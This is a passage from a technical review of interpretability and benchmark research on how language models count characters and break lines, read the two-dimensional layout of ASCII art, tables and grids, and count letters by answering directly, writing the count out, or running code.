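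A more thorough method would add up the probabilities of all the next words that don't fit. Suppose 8 characters remain on the line and, without line breaks, the model would give a 60% probability to words that are too long and 40% to words that fit. With this method, it would give the newline 60%. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and didn't find this relationship. Haiku seems to rely on the length of the most likely word instead.

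### The word comes before the newline

The tin and aluminum prompts show that the model infers something about the next word before it predicts the newline. The prompts differ only in the atomic number, and "13" is as long as "50", so the line width, character count and number of characters remaining are the same. The atomic number can therefore affect the line break only through what it implies about the next word. The attribution graph contains a feature for "aluminum" that feeds into the break predictor, so the model infers the word itself and not only that it is long.

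All of this happens in a single run of the network, at the token "called". The model outputs the newline first, but it has the word "aluminum" available before it chooses the newline.

English articles pose a similar problem, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

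In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" more likely. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so the planned word seems to influence the article largely through intermediate features. In Haiku, break predictors play a similar intermediate role between "aluminum" and the newline.

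Even very small models can break lines if they have enough context, according to Gurnee and colleagues. These models may do this without accurately predicting the next word, since breaking the line whenever only a few characters remain is often right. That rule can't distinguish the "tin" prompt from the "aluminum" prompt, because both have 8 characters left. It would also break some lines too early. Todd and colleagues found that the first newline Llama-3.1-8B predicted on a line came too early 33.9% of the time, when the next word would still have fit. But a wrong character count or line width could cause the same error.

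After the newline, the model still has to produce the word. The attribution graph covers only the newline prediction, so it doesn't show whether the same "aluminum" feature is also responsible for the word on the next line. Haiku can also get information from features that respond to the number of characters left when the previous line ended. Since the word needs a space before it, a word that didn't fit must have at least that many letters. In this case the line ended 8 characters early, and "aluminum" has 8 letters.

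## How well does the line-break account hold up?

The evidence for this account comes mostly from ordinary wrapped prose in a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the account is right that attention heads measure a line from the previous newline, then a string that draws their attention away from that newline should disrupt the model's line breaking.

### Strings that mislead the count

Gurnee and colleagues found such a string by examining the counting heads in a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@" instead. Git uses "@@" as a delimiter in diffs, which are listings of changes to a file. A block of changes starts with a marker such as "@@ -14,30 +31,24 @@", and code can follow on the same line. That code starts partway along the line, so it makes sense to count from the marker rather than the newline.

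In ordinary prose, it would be a mistake for the attention heads to treat "@@" like a newline. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. Before the insertion, the model gave a newline a probability of 79%. Afterwards, the heads split their attention between the earlier newline and "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the next newline.

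To test whether any meaningless insertion would do this, the researchers tried 180 different two-character strings in the same two places. Half repeated one character, like "@@", but repetition made no clear difference. Most strings had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these come from code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that diverted the heads' attention more also tended to change the newline's probability more.

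The failure supports the account because Gurnee and colleagues predicted it from the behaviour of particular attention heads. A model that broke the line after a certain number of tokens should not react more strongly to "||" than to other pairs. But the evidence is a correlation, because code-like strings also make a passage look less like prose, which could separately change the heads' attention and the expected next word. A stricter test, which the researchers do not report, would leave "@@" in the text and force the heads' attention back to the newline. If the line break returned, the shift in attention must have caused the error.

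They do have evidence about the direction of the error. When they asked the model which of two lines was shorter, inserting "@@" in one could change its answer, regardless of the order of the choices. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as shorter. This is what we would expect if the count restarted at "@@". For example, a 40-character line with "@@" halfway along would seem to have about 20 characters, fewer than a 30-character line. If "@@" were near the start, the 40-character line would still seem longer.

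The researchers made one other successful prediction from the account. After finding the first boundary head, they inferred that there had to be others because the output needed to be curved, and then found them.

### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech tested whether other models can do the task, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. At each true line end, a model scored a point if its most likely next token contained a newline. This rule makes different tokenizers comparable, since some of them merge newlines with other characters. T-Tech then trained linear probes to read the line character count at every layer:

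| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer for the probe | Probe's R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (Gemma-3 family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

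The largest GPT-2 scored 44 points lower than Pythia-410m despite having almost four times as many parameters, so size matters less than one might expect. T-Tech suggests that the training text explains the difference. This is plausible because EleutherAI trained Pythia on a collection that includes source code, emails, chat logs and court opinions, all of which often have fixed line widths. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit. But the two families also encode token positions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

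The accuracy figures cover only the places where a line should end, so a model that predicted too many newlines would not score lower. A readable count is also not enough for a model to break lines well. Probes could read the count slightly more easily in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-160m found far fewer line ends.

In Haiku, a probe could read the count almost perfectly after the first two layers. In T-Tech's models, the best layer was always a later one, usually between the third and the sixth. As in Haiku, the averages for each count formed a smooth curve in most of these models, but three dimensions captured nearly all of its variance, while Haiku's curve needed six to reach 95%.

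The single line width makes these results hard to interpret. If every line is at most 150 characters wide, the space left is always 150 minus the character count, so a linear probe can read either equally well. In Haiku these are separate quantities, and the model computes the space left later than the count. T-Tech's probes may have read the space left, or a mixture of the two, which could partly explain why they worked best in later layers.

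A similar problem affects T-Tech's claim about the curve's shape. In a plot of the first two PCA directions, the point for each count moves around the centre as the count rises. T-Tech fitted a period of about 155 for the stronger models and noted that it matches the line length. (The post gives the unit as tokens, but its positions are characters.) However, PCA turns almost any smoothly changing series of vectors into waves whose length depends on the length of the series. Let t run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at its end, and take the two slowest such waves with equal size:

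x = cos(πt), y = cos(2πt).

The point moves from (1, 1) through (0, −1) to (−1, 1), a turn of 270 degrees over 149 steps, or about 1.8 degrees per character. T-Tech measured between 1.76 and 1.94 degrees in four models, including GPT-2, which can hardly do the task. The turning is therefore weak evidence of a special code for line position. Wrapping the same documents at 80 characters would show whether the period comes from the model or the test.

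### Tests that change the count

T-Tech's probes can't show that these models use the count. Todd and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by intervening at layer 5, where both their probes and T-Tech's worked best for that model. When they removed the three main directions of the counting manifold, line-breaking errors rose sharply at every width they tested. Removing three random directions had no effect.

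Other experiments by Todd and colleagues complicate this account. For line widths up to 300 characters, the unmodified model broke lines an average of 13.5 characters from the right place. The researchers then trained small additions to the model's weights in two ways. Ordinary training on the correct newlines reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. The other method did not use the model's output and only pushed layer 5's representation of the count towards an ideal helix, which reduced the error to 7.3 characters.

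The model needs the count, but noise in the helix's three dimensions is not the main reason for its mistakes. When the researchers copied only the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying other directions, or vectors from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement.

Part of the error may come from misjudging the line width. With only one to three finished lines as evidence, the original model's error was 32.9 characters, and ordinary training reduced it to 6.8. The number of earlier lines doesn't affect how hard it is to count characters in the current one, but it does determine how much evidence the model has about the width. The model may also need several lines before it treats the text as wrapped, whereas training only on wrapped text would teach it to assume wrapping from the start.

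Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give another reason for caution about the best layer for a probe. The layer where a count is easiest to see can be far from the layers where intervening on it has the most effect. They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and examined Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. A clear spiral appeared only around layers 18 to 22, which matches T-Tech's best layer for that model. Yet interventions on the count had a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, where the curve looked like a compressed line.

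They also looked at transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP. At layer 20, eight transcoder features had clear peaks at particular positions in the line, and seven of them each closely tracked a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues needed a learned dictionary to find such features in Haiku, but looking at individual neurons would have been enough to find most of them in Gemma. Removing such neurons reduced newline accuracy only slightly, so these late features may contribute little to predicting the newline.

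### Other tasks with a length limit

Language models also compare a position with a stored length outside line breaking. Dunefsky and colleagues searched 10,000 text samples for places where the countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B produced the same kind of output as they do just before the end of a sentence of requested length. They found such output near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, of DNA sequences, and of SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 hexadecimal digits. The model also stores a length stated in the prompt much as it stores one it has inferred. The researchers chose the published examples by hand, so the examples show the range of uses but not how common each one is. They also did not test whether the heads affect the model's predictions in these cases.

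Bassi and Tomar found less agreement on the tasks they studied. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and the size of a number needed four or five, with no clear order. Bracket depth seemed to fit best, with one dimension capturing over 90% of the variance between the averages. But in one of the models, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. So that dimension may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them rather than track depth.

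Bassi and Tomar's interventions don't resolve the matter. When they swapped the directions along which the averages differ most, probes could no longer read the value. That result was almost inevitable, because probes depend on those differences. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model's own output changes.

### Earlier signs of a line counter

Researchers had seen a line counter long before these studies. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei examined networks that read text one character at a time. One cell started each line at a high value, which fell slowly with every character until the next newline. This network didn't have to add up token lengths, because it read single characters.

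The single falling number in the recurrent network may not contradict the argument that one dimension is too few. That argument depends partly on how transformers rescale their vectors, and the recurrent network worked differently. The researchers also inspected cells one at a time, which could easily miss a code spread over several of them.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) analyzed a 70-million-parameter model and found newline prediction among 400 groups of skills. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the analysis grouped predictions by their gradients, which describe how training on each prediction would change the model's parameters. Two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network. The model belongs to the Pythia family. T-Tech's 160-million-parameter version of Pythia found only 36.1% of line ends at 150 characters, so a small model can evidently have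 the skill without being reliable on long lines.

In 2023, before the work on Haiku, Adam Yedidia observed a rippled curve in GPT-2, whose learned vectors for token positions form a helix. GPT-2 therefore represents how many tokens have passed in an orderly way, but it still tracks characters poorly.

### What the account leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width. They suggest that it might use the longest line so far or a moving average that favours recent lines. The first four lines of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, are 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters long. The longest line matches the width exactly. A moving average that gives half its weight to the newest line ends at 37.5, so the model would have to add a few characters to reach 40. If a document switched from lines of 100 characters to lines of 50, the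 longest would stay at 100, while the average would fall to about 56 after three lines. Where the model breaks the next line could then show which method it uses. The tests described so far can't show this because they use one width per document.

The boundary heads make this problem harder. They attend to a newline when the current count is slightly below the line length stored at that newline. In the Gettysburg example, they should therefore attend to the newline after the 34-character line too early, at around 30 characters. Some mechanism must discount the short lines, but nobody has identified it.

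The account also doesn't fully explain how the model handles words of several tokens. The analysis of the final decision used the length of the next token, but a line can't break in the middle of a word. In Gemma, for instance, the first token of "osphresiology" is "osph". If 8 characters remain on the line, a space and "osph" fit, but the whole word doesn't. A model that compared only the first token's length with the space left would start the word and run over the limit. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the final decision must involve more than they could identify.

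It is also unclear how Haiku usually breaks lines in the right places despite the uncertainty in its count. In the Gettysburg example, the next word would overrun the limit by 2, 2, 9 and 1 characters at the four line ends, so three of the four decisions depend on one or two characters. The probes on Haiku's early layers had a typical error of 5 characters. If the errors followed a normal distribution and the model used the probes' estimate directly, it would break the line correctly about 58% of the time for an overrun of 1, 66% for 2 and 96% for 9.

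Later layers sharpen the estimate, which must explain some of the discrepancy. Errors in the character count and the line width may also cancel, because the model seems to compute both in a similar way. For instance, if it underestimates long tokens in every line, both numbers will be too low, but the difference between them will be less affected. No one has measured how much either effect contributes.

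Gurnee and colleagues list other cases they did not study. A model may predict several possible next words of different lengths, or the width of a document may vary. Markdown links are also difficult because their addresses take up characters in the source that don't appear on the rendered page.

### Common tasks and clean mechanisms

Gurnee and colleagues advise researchers to look for clear mechanisms in tasks that are common in training text. Results from the open models partly support this advice. GPT-2 was the worst at breaking lines and had the least orderly curve. But Pythia-160m missed most line ends despite having a fairly clean curve, so a model can have a clear representation without performing the task reliably.

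If they are right, letter counting is unlikely to have a similar explanation, because a model that learned it from scattered examples may rely on several rough cues. Researchers may lack a causal account of letter counting partly because most models have no single mechanism for it.

Tracking line length and counting letters differ in more than frequency. Every token in wrapped text changes the same running count, and the model can use that count at the end of each line. To track letters the same way, it would need up to 26 separate counts, almost all of which it would never use. A small error in line length also doesn't matter when the next word clearly fits or clearly doesn't, but an error of even one makes a letter count wrong.

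A training experiment could show how much of the difference is due to frequency. Researchers could start with two identical models, train one on many letter-counting questions that it must answer without spelling the word, and then apply the tests that worked for line breaking. If practice produces clean mechanisms, replacing the count inside the trained model should change its answer to the new number, even for words not in the training questions. If the model improved but no such replacement worked, frequent practice would not be enough to explain why the line counter is so orderly.

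## Can models read the two-dimensional layout of text?

To break a line, a model needs only the number of characters since the last newline, and an error of a few characters often does no harm. To find the character directly above another, it needs the exact count in both rows. The models tested so far can read small grids and recognise many ASCII drawings, but their accuracy usually falls as the grid grows.

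### A face in three rows

Take a face made of spaces, letters and symbols:

```
  o   o
    ^
  -----
```

The eyes are in columns 3 and 7, the nose is in column 5, and the mouth covers columns 3 to 7. Suppose the tokenizer merges each run of spaces into one token, except that the last space joins the symbol after it. With "·" for a space and the newlines left out, the model receives:

| Row | Tokens | Columns covered by each token |
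|---|---|---|
| 1 | "·", "·o", "··", "·o" | 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 |
| 2 | "···", "·^" | 1–3, 4–5 |
| 3 | "·", "·-----" | 1, 2–7 |

A token's position in its row is a poor guide to its column. The second token contains the left eye in row 1 but the nose in row 2. The number of tokens between one row and the next also varies. If each newline is one token, the token above the nose comes four tokens before it, but the nose comes only three tokens before the mouth. An attention head therefore can't find the row above by always attending the same number of tokens back.

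Adding one space at the start of row 1 changes only one integer in the drawing, because the first token becomes "··" and the others stay the same. But both eyes move right, to columns 4 and 8, so the nose is no longer midway between them and the right eye is beyond the end of the mouth.

Probes on the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku were typically off by 5 characters when estimating the running character count in a line. If the errors in two rows were independent, the estimated difference between their column positions would typically be off by 5√2 ≈ 7 characters, which is more than the width of the face. The count is probably more precise near the start of a line, and rows made of similar tokens may have similar errors that cancel out. Even so, matching columns requires much more precision than most line breaks do.

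A model that misreads the face may not represent each character's column accurately. Even with accurate columns, it may fail to compare them across rows, or it may get the layout right but not recognise the shape as a face.

### Does the model have the column?

Tables provide the clearest evidence that models represent columns, but table columns are an easier case. In Markdown, a plain-text format, vertical bars separate a table's cells, so a cell's column is the number of bars since the newline, however wide the cells are. Bassi and Tomar trained probes on tables with up to 15 rows and 9 columns. In three open models, the probes identified the column with 98.3% to 99.6% accuracy and the row with 75% to 82%. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that are active on the separators of particular rows or columns.

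To tell which table column a cell is in, a model probably has to count bars, because a bar can be the same token in every column. Bassi and Tomar suggest instead that the model can get the column from the token itself, but their probes worked best roughly halfway through each network, which fits a count better than a property of the embedding. None of this shows that models track character columns, because an extra space inside a cell shifts every later character in the row without changing the cell's column number.

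*Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) asked models which quarter of a square grid of dots contained an X. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time on the five smallest grid sizes and 22% on the five largest, which went up to 300 × 300. Guessing would give 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 98% to about 60%, with or without written-out reasoning. These older models usually named the right quarter for the position they had assigned to the X, so most of their mistakes came from locating it.

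Hidden token lengths can't explain these mistakes in the OpenAI models. The grids had a space between neighbouring dots, and OpenAI's tokenizer made each dot and its space one token, so a column number was a count of tokens. When Bai and colleagues removed the spaces, the dots merged into tokens of varying length, up to 32 dots each, and accuracy rose. Having fewer tokens to count apparently helped more than the varying lengths hurt.

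The same change had the opposite effect when the models had to find a word in a grid of letters. Without spaces, the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters into fragments, and accuracy fell faster as the grids grew. The best format for a grid therefore depends on whether the task requires counting past empty cells or reading individual letters.

### Does it compare columns across rows?

In the word searches, models did best on words written from left to right, next best on words written backwards in a row, and worst on words running upwards. Backwards words are also unusual but stay in one row, so comparing rows seems to add difficulty. But vertical words are also rare in training text, which could explain the ranking instead.

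Transposing a matrix turns its rows into columns, so a model must collect the number at the same position in every row. Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, trained GLM-4-9B on matrices written as text, and Glyph, a related model with a vision encoder, on images of the same matrices. GLM-4-9B's share of perfect answers fell from 92.7% for 12 × 12 matrices to 0.8% for 20 × 20, while Glyph's was still 90.8% at the larger size.

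They also tested models on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. Accuracy fell from 86.5% on 4 × 4 grids to 46.6% on 8 × 8 when the grids were given as text, but stayed above 99.7% when they were given as images.

The scoring exaggerates both declines, because one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each entry right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an n × n grid entirely right with probability

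P = p^(n²), so p = P^(1/n²).

For the transposed matrices, the error rate per entry would rise from about 0.05% to 1.2%, more than twentyfold. For the Game of Life, it would rise only from about 0.9% to 1.2%, so most of that decline comes from larger grids having more cells. Transposition errors were most common in the lower right of the matrix, where row and column numbers are highest, as we would expect if the model lost count. (This clustering also means that the errors aren't really independent.)

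Images help only if they preserve the layout. When Lo and colleagues rendered the matrix as a wrapped line of text in an image, its columns no longer lined up, and the vision model did worse than the text model. But the researchers acknowledge that the two models also differ in their training and input systems. The text version separated the numbers with commas, so this experiment, too, tested counting entries rather than characters.

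Copying a string poses a similar problem of matching positions. A model can find the character at the same position in the original, or it can search for the last few characters it wrote and copy whatever followed them. The search goes wrong when the string repeats itself. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made errors on many strings well within their length limits, and did worse on more repetitive strings. Rows of a table or drawing often resemble one another, so a model that searches this way could easily end up in the wrong place.

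Wen and colleagues trace part of the problem to RoPE, the usual method of encoding token positions. RoPE rotates queries and keys so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are, but when a model copies a string, the distance between each copied token and its original changes with the string's length. Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a position within the row. With 2D-RoPE, a one-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 tokens copied strings over a thousand times as long without error. They also prove that no one-layer model with ordinary RoPE can copy every string of up to five tokens drawn from two symbols, though two layers are enough in principle.

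This method wouldn't line up ordinary ASCII art, because it counts tokens. In the face above, it would put the nose in the same column as the left eye. Its success also doesn't show whether ordinary models lack the positions or an easy way to compare them, because it supplies both.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* reports that models focus their attention on the cells relevant to a question. They might find those cells by their contents instead of their columns, so attention patterns also leave open whether models read the layout.

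Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that traces how a model's components compare columns in different rows. The boundary heads in Haiku, which compare the current character count with a width stored at a newline, suggest one possible mechanism. A similar head could compare the current count with the counts stored at tokens in earlier rows, though nobody has shown that any model has such a head. It would match the same column in every earlier row, so it would also need information about which row is directly above. The model would then have to pick out the right character within the token.

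Without that kind of evidence, wrong answers can't show whether a model lacks exact character columns or has them but doesn't compare them. Bai and colleagues could separate errors in locating a symbol from errors in later reasoning, but a model could mislocate the symbol either because it lacks the columns or because it doesn't compare them.

### Does it recognise the shape?

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ASCIIBench*, collected 5,135 ASCII drawings in 752 categories and asked models to choose the right category from four options. They gave the drawings as text, as images, or as both. The scores, in percent, are:

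| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.6 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.3 | – | – |

Images make the columns visible, so a large gain from images suggests that a model had trouble with the layout. Claude and GPT-5-mini gained about 16 points. GPT-4o gained only 2, so most of its errors probably have another cause, such as not recognising the shape. Some drawings or categories may also be ambiguous, since all four models scored close to 77% on images. Luo and colleagues report no human scores to show how many of the drawings are recognisable. They also limited answers to 50 tokens, which left almost no room for written-out reasoning.

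A correct answer doesn't prove that a model read the layout. The drawings come from a public website, so models may have seen them in training, and a few distinctive characters in one row may reveal the subject. *From Building Blocks to Planning* (Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies found models far worse than people at recognising shapes and at moving or rotating them.

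There is evidence from inside the network that recognizing ASCII art depends on more than one row. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active for the eyes of an ASCII face, for eyes in drawing code and for descriptions of eyes in several languages. It was active for an "@" below the top of a head but not for an "@" alone. The feature also responded to changes in the number of characters in each line, as we would expect if Haiku used the layout. But such changes also alter the tokens, so this response doesn't prove that Haiku matched columns.

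Such features can affect what a model draws. When the researchers reversed a feature for "smile" in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it drew a frown instead, in both ASCII and drawing code. They describe the results as preliminary and didn't trace how the earlier rows activate these features.

### Does practice at drawing help?

Luo and colleagues also had older GPT models draw pictures, and used CLIP, a model that compares images, to test whether drawings of the same thing looked alike. CLIP barely distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones (AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Luo and colleagues attribute this to the drawings in one place and to CLIP in another, so the score is weak evidence of how well the models drew.

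A stricter test has a known right answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, wrote descriptions of up to eight objects, such as one object being above or to the left of another, and paired each with a correct ASCII grid. They measured how many of the described relations a model's drawing reproduced, and how often the model answered questions about the objects correctly. They also trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of drawing grids from descriptions, describing grids, or both. The scores are in percent:

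| Model | Relations drawn correctly | Answers from description | Answers from correct grid | Answers after drawing its own grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 | 85.8 | 90.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to draw | 67.9 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to describe | 24.1 | 73.7 | 87.4 | 70.2 |
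| Qwen3-30B, trained on both | 64.6 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |

Before this training, the models were much better at using a correct grid than at drawing one. Drawing a grid first made their answers less accurate, presumably because the drawings contained so many mistakes. In a small preliminary test, people also answered more accurately with a grid than with only a description.

Training Qwen to draw raised its accuracy by 7 points when it answered from descriptions, even when it drew nothing. But its accuracy when given correct grids fell from 83.2% to 78.6%. The drawing practice therefore seems to have taught it to work out positions from words rather than to read layout. Training it to describe grids did improve its reading of them.

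Huang and colleagues also report gains on three outside tests of spatial reasoning in words and credit the drawing practice, but the evidence for that is mixed. On SpartQA, training to draw added 43.3 points to a score of 26.5%, but training to describe added 44.2. On a route-finding task from the bAbI test set, drawing added 17.0 points and describing added 10.7. On StepGame, drawing added 9.9 points, while describing lowered the score by 6.1.

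Tahmasbi and colleagues show that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model can learn to work with ASCII shapes. They trained it on single shifts, rotations and changes of size, then on combining these to turn one shape into another. It averaged a reward of 2.46 out of a maximum of 2.7 when a program redrew the grid after every step, but only 1.72 when the grid was never redrawn and the model had to work out the effect of its earlier steps.

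## When is running code the only dependable route?

A program can count letters, break lines or redraw an ASCII grid for a model. Without one, the model has to answer immediately or write out the characters first. Running code is the most exact of the three routes, but the model still has to choose it, write a correct program and give it the right text.

### Two tasks by each route

ChatGPT's Voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen" in September. The three routes to the right answer look like this:

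| Route | What the model writes | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | The whole count, in a single run |
| Written out | s 0, e 1, v 1, e 2, n 2, t 2, e 3, e 4, n 4, so 4 | Nine letters and nine updates of the count |
| Code | `"seventeen".count("e")` | The word, the letter and the operation |

Wrapping a paragraph at 72 columns usually means putting as many whole words on each line as fit within 72 characters. For the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address, the correct lines are:

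| Line | First word | Last word | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four | this | 64 |
| 2 | continent, | the | 67 |
| 3 | proposition | equal. | 43 |

A model that does this directly adds the newlines as it writes, using its internal estimate of how many characters are on the line. After "this" the count is 64, and "continent," would bring it to 75. If the estimate is three characters too low, "continent," seems to fit exactly. The second line would then start with "a" and end with "proposition", and the third would start with "that". This one small error changes every line. The best open model in T-Tech's test missed more than a fifth of line ends, even though the lines were 150 characters wide.

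In the written-out version, the model writes the running total after each word, from "Four 4, score 10, and 14, seven 20" through "this 64, continent, 75". Because 75 exceeds the 72-character limit, it then starts a new line and resets the count to 10, the length of "continent," with its comma. In Python, `textwrap.fill(text, width=72)` wraps the whole text in one call.

### Why writing the letters out helps

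A direct answer depends on what the model has learned about the letters inside each token, and on attention heads that combine this information. When the model writes "s e v e n t e e n", each letter is usually a separate token with its own embedding and position. It still has to know the spelling, but large models seldom get that wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, spelled every test word correctly even before its conversion to bytes.

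Spelling out a word doesn't count its letters, so writing a running count also helps. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, explain that a network with a fixed number of layers can update a total only a limited number of times in one run. If it writes down the total, the next run can continue from there. To get from "e 3" to "e 4", the model needs only the last total, the new letter and the letter it is looking for. This argument applies to counting one item at a time. For a short word, a network could instead add up stored counts for each token, which takes few layers.

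Boman proposes a test of whether a model uses the letters it has written. Researchers would insert a correct spelling before the answer in one run and a slightly corrupted one in another. Suppose the model is counting the e's in "seventeen". If inserting "s e v e n t e n" lowered its answer from 4 to 3, the model would be counting the written letters. If the answer stayed at 4, it would be getting the number from somewhere else.

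Related evidence comes from a different task. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B a list of swaps between objects and asked where the objects ended up. Replacing the internal vectors at the last swap with vectors from a different list often changed the model's direct answers. When the model reasoned in writing first, it rebuilt the answer from the prompt, and the replacement lost its effect in 38 of 39 cases.

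### How small errors add up

Each written step can go wrong. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the probability that they all succeed is pⁿ, as with adding up token lengths.

At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | below 0.01% |
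| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

The Gettysburg sentence has 30 words, so a model that adds each word's length correctly 99% of the time would get the total right 74% of the time. For a 100-word paragraph, this falls to 37%. This calculation underestimates success at line wrapping, where small errors often do no harm, and is more accurate for letter counts.

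Real errors are not independent, however. A model may get every later step wrong after losing its place once, or it may catch a slip by checking its work. In the experiments on written-out counting, both the size and the timing of the failures differ from what the formula predicts.

### Experiments on written-out counting

The clearest early results come from Zhang, Cao and You's test of GPT-4o mini in 2024. The model counted the a's in random strings of a's and b's, either directly or by written-out counting. The researchers also varied the format. In an unspaced string, the tokenizer merges neighbouring letters. With quotation marks and commas around the letters, each letter is a separate token. The scores, in percent, come from 1,000 strings per condition:

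| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20, written out | 20–30, direct | 20–30, written out | 30–40, direct | 30–40, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspaced | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Neither separating the letters nor writing out the count was enough alone. With separated letters but no written count, GPT-4o mini got only 7.9% of the longest strings right. On unspaced strings of more than 20 letters, writing out the count was less accurate than answering directly. Uzan and Pinter object that inserted characters make the text unlike anything in training. That objection applies to comparisons between formats, but not to the gain from 50.7% to 96.8%, because the input was the same in both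 cases.

These scores fall faster than pⁿ predicts. A score of 96.8% at about 15 letters implies 99.8% reliability per letter, which would give 93% at 35 letters. The model scored 56.1%, or about 98.4% per letter, so it was less reliable on each letter when the string was longer, perhaps because it lost its place among so many similar letters.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested seven newer open models on whether they could tell which of two letters had appeared more often. Each message contained only one letter, so tokenization did not obscure the letters. With 40 letters, the two counts typically differed by four, for example 22 against 18. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, direct answers were about as good as an uninformed guess, and they depended far too much on the last few letters. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their answers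 improved and gave almost equal weight to every letter.

Xue and colleagues examined the models' attention during reasoning. In the examples they inspected, attention moved through the original letters one by one while the model wrote intermediate counts, and the final answer drew partly on those counts. They conclude that written reasoning probably builds a count that direct answers lack, rather than retrieving an existing one. Attention patterns alone can't prove this, but the conclusion fits Dai and Fan's result with the swapped objects.

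The models needed more reasoning as the number of letters rose, and practice didn't remove that need. When they played ten games in a row without written reasoning, learning after each answer whether it was right, their answers became more confident and less accurate.

### Where written-out counting breaks down

Dai and Fan measured how far current models can count. They gave 205 models a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained, adding one item at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Models also made occasional mistakes on shorter lists, so a capacity of 50 doesn't mean the model is dependable up to 50.

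The study compared each of 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. A larger token limit hardly helped. Other studies did find gains, but the items in this one were all identical. If a model writes "37" after an "a", nothing in the original list shows which "a" that was, whereas the neighbouring letters in "seventeen" help the model keep its place.

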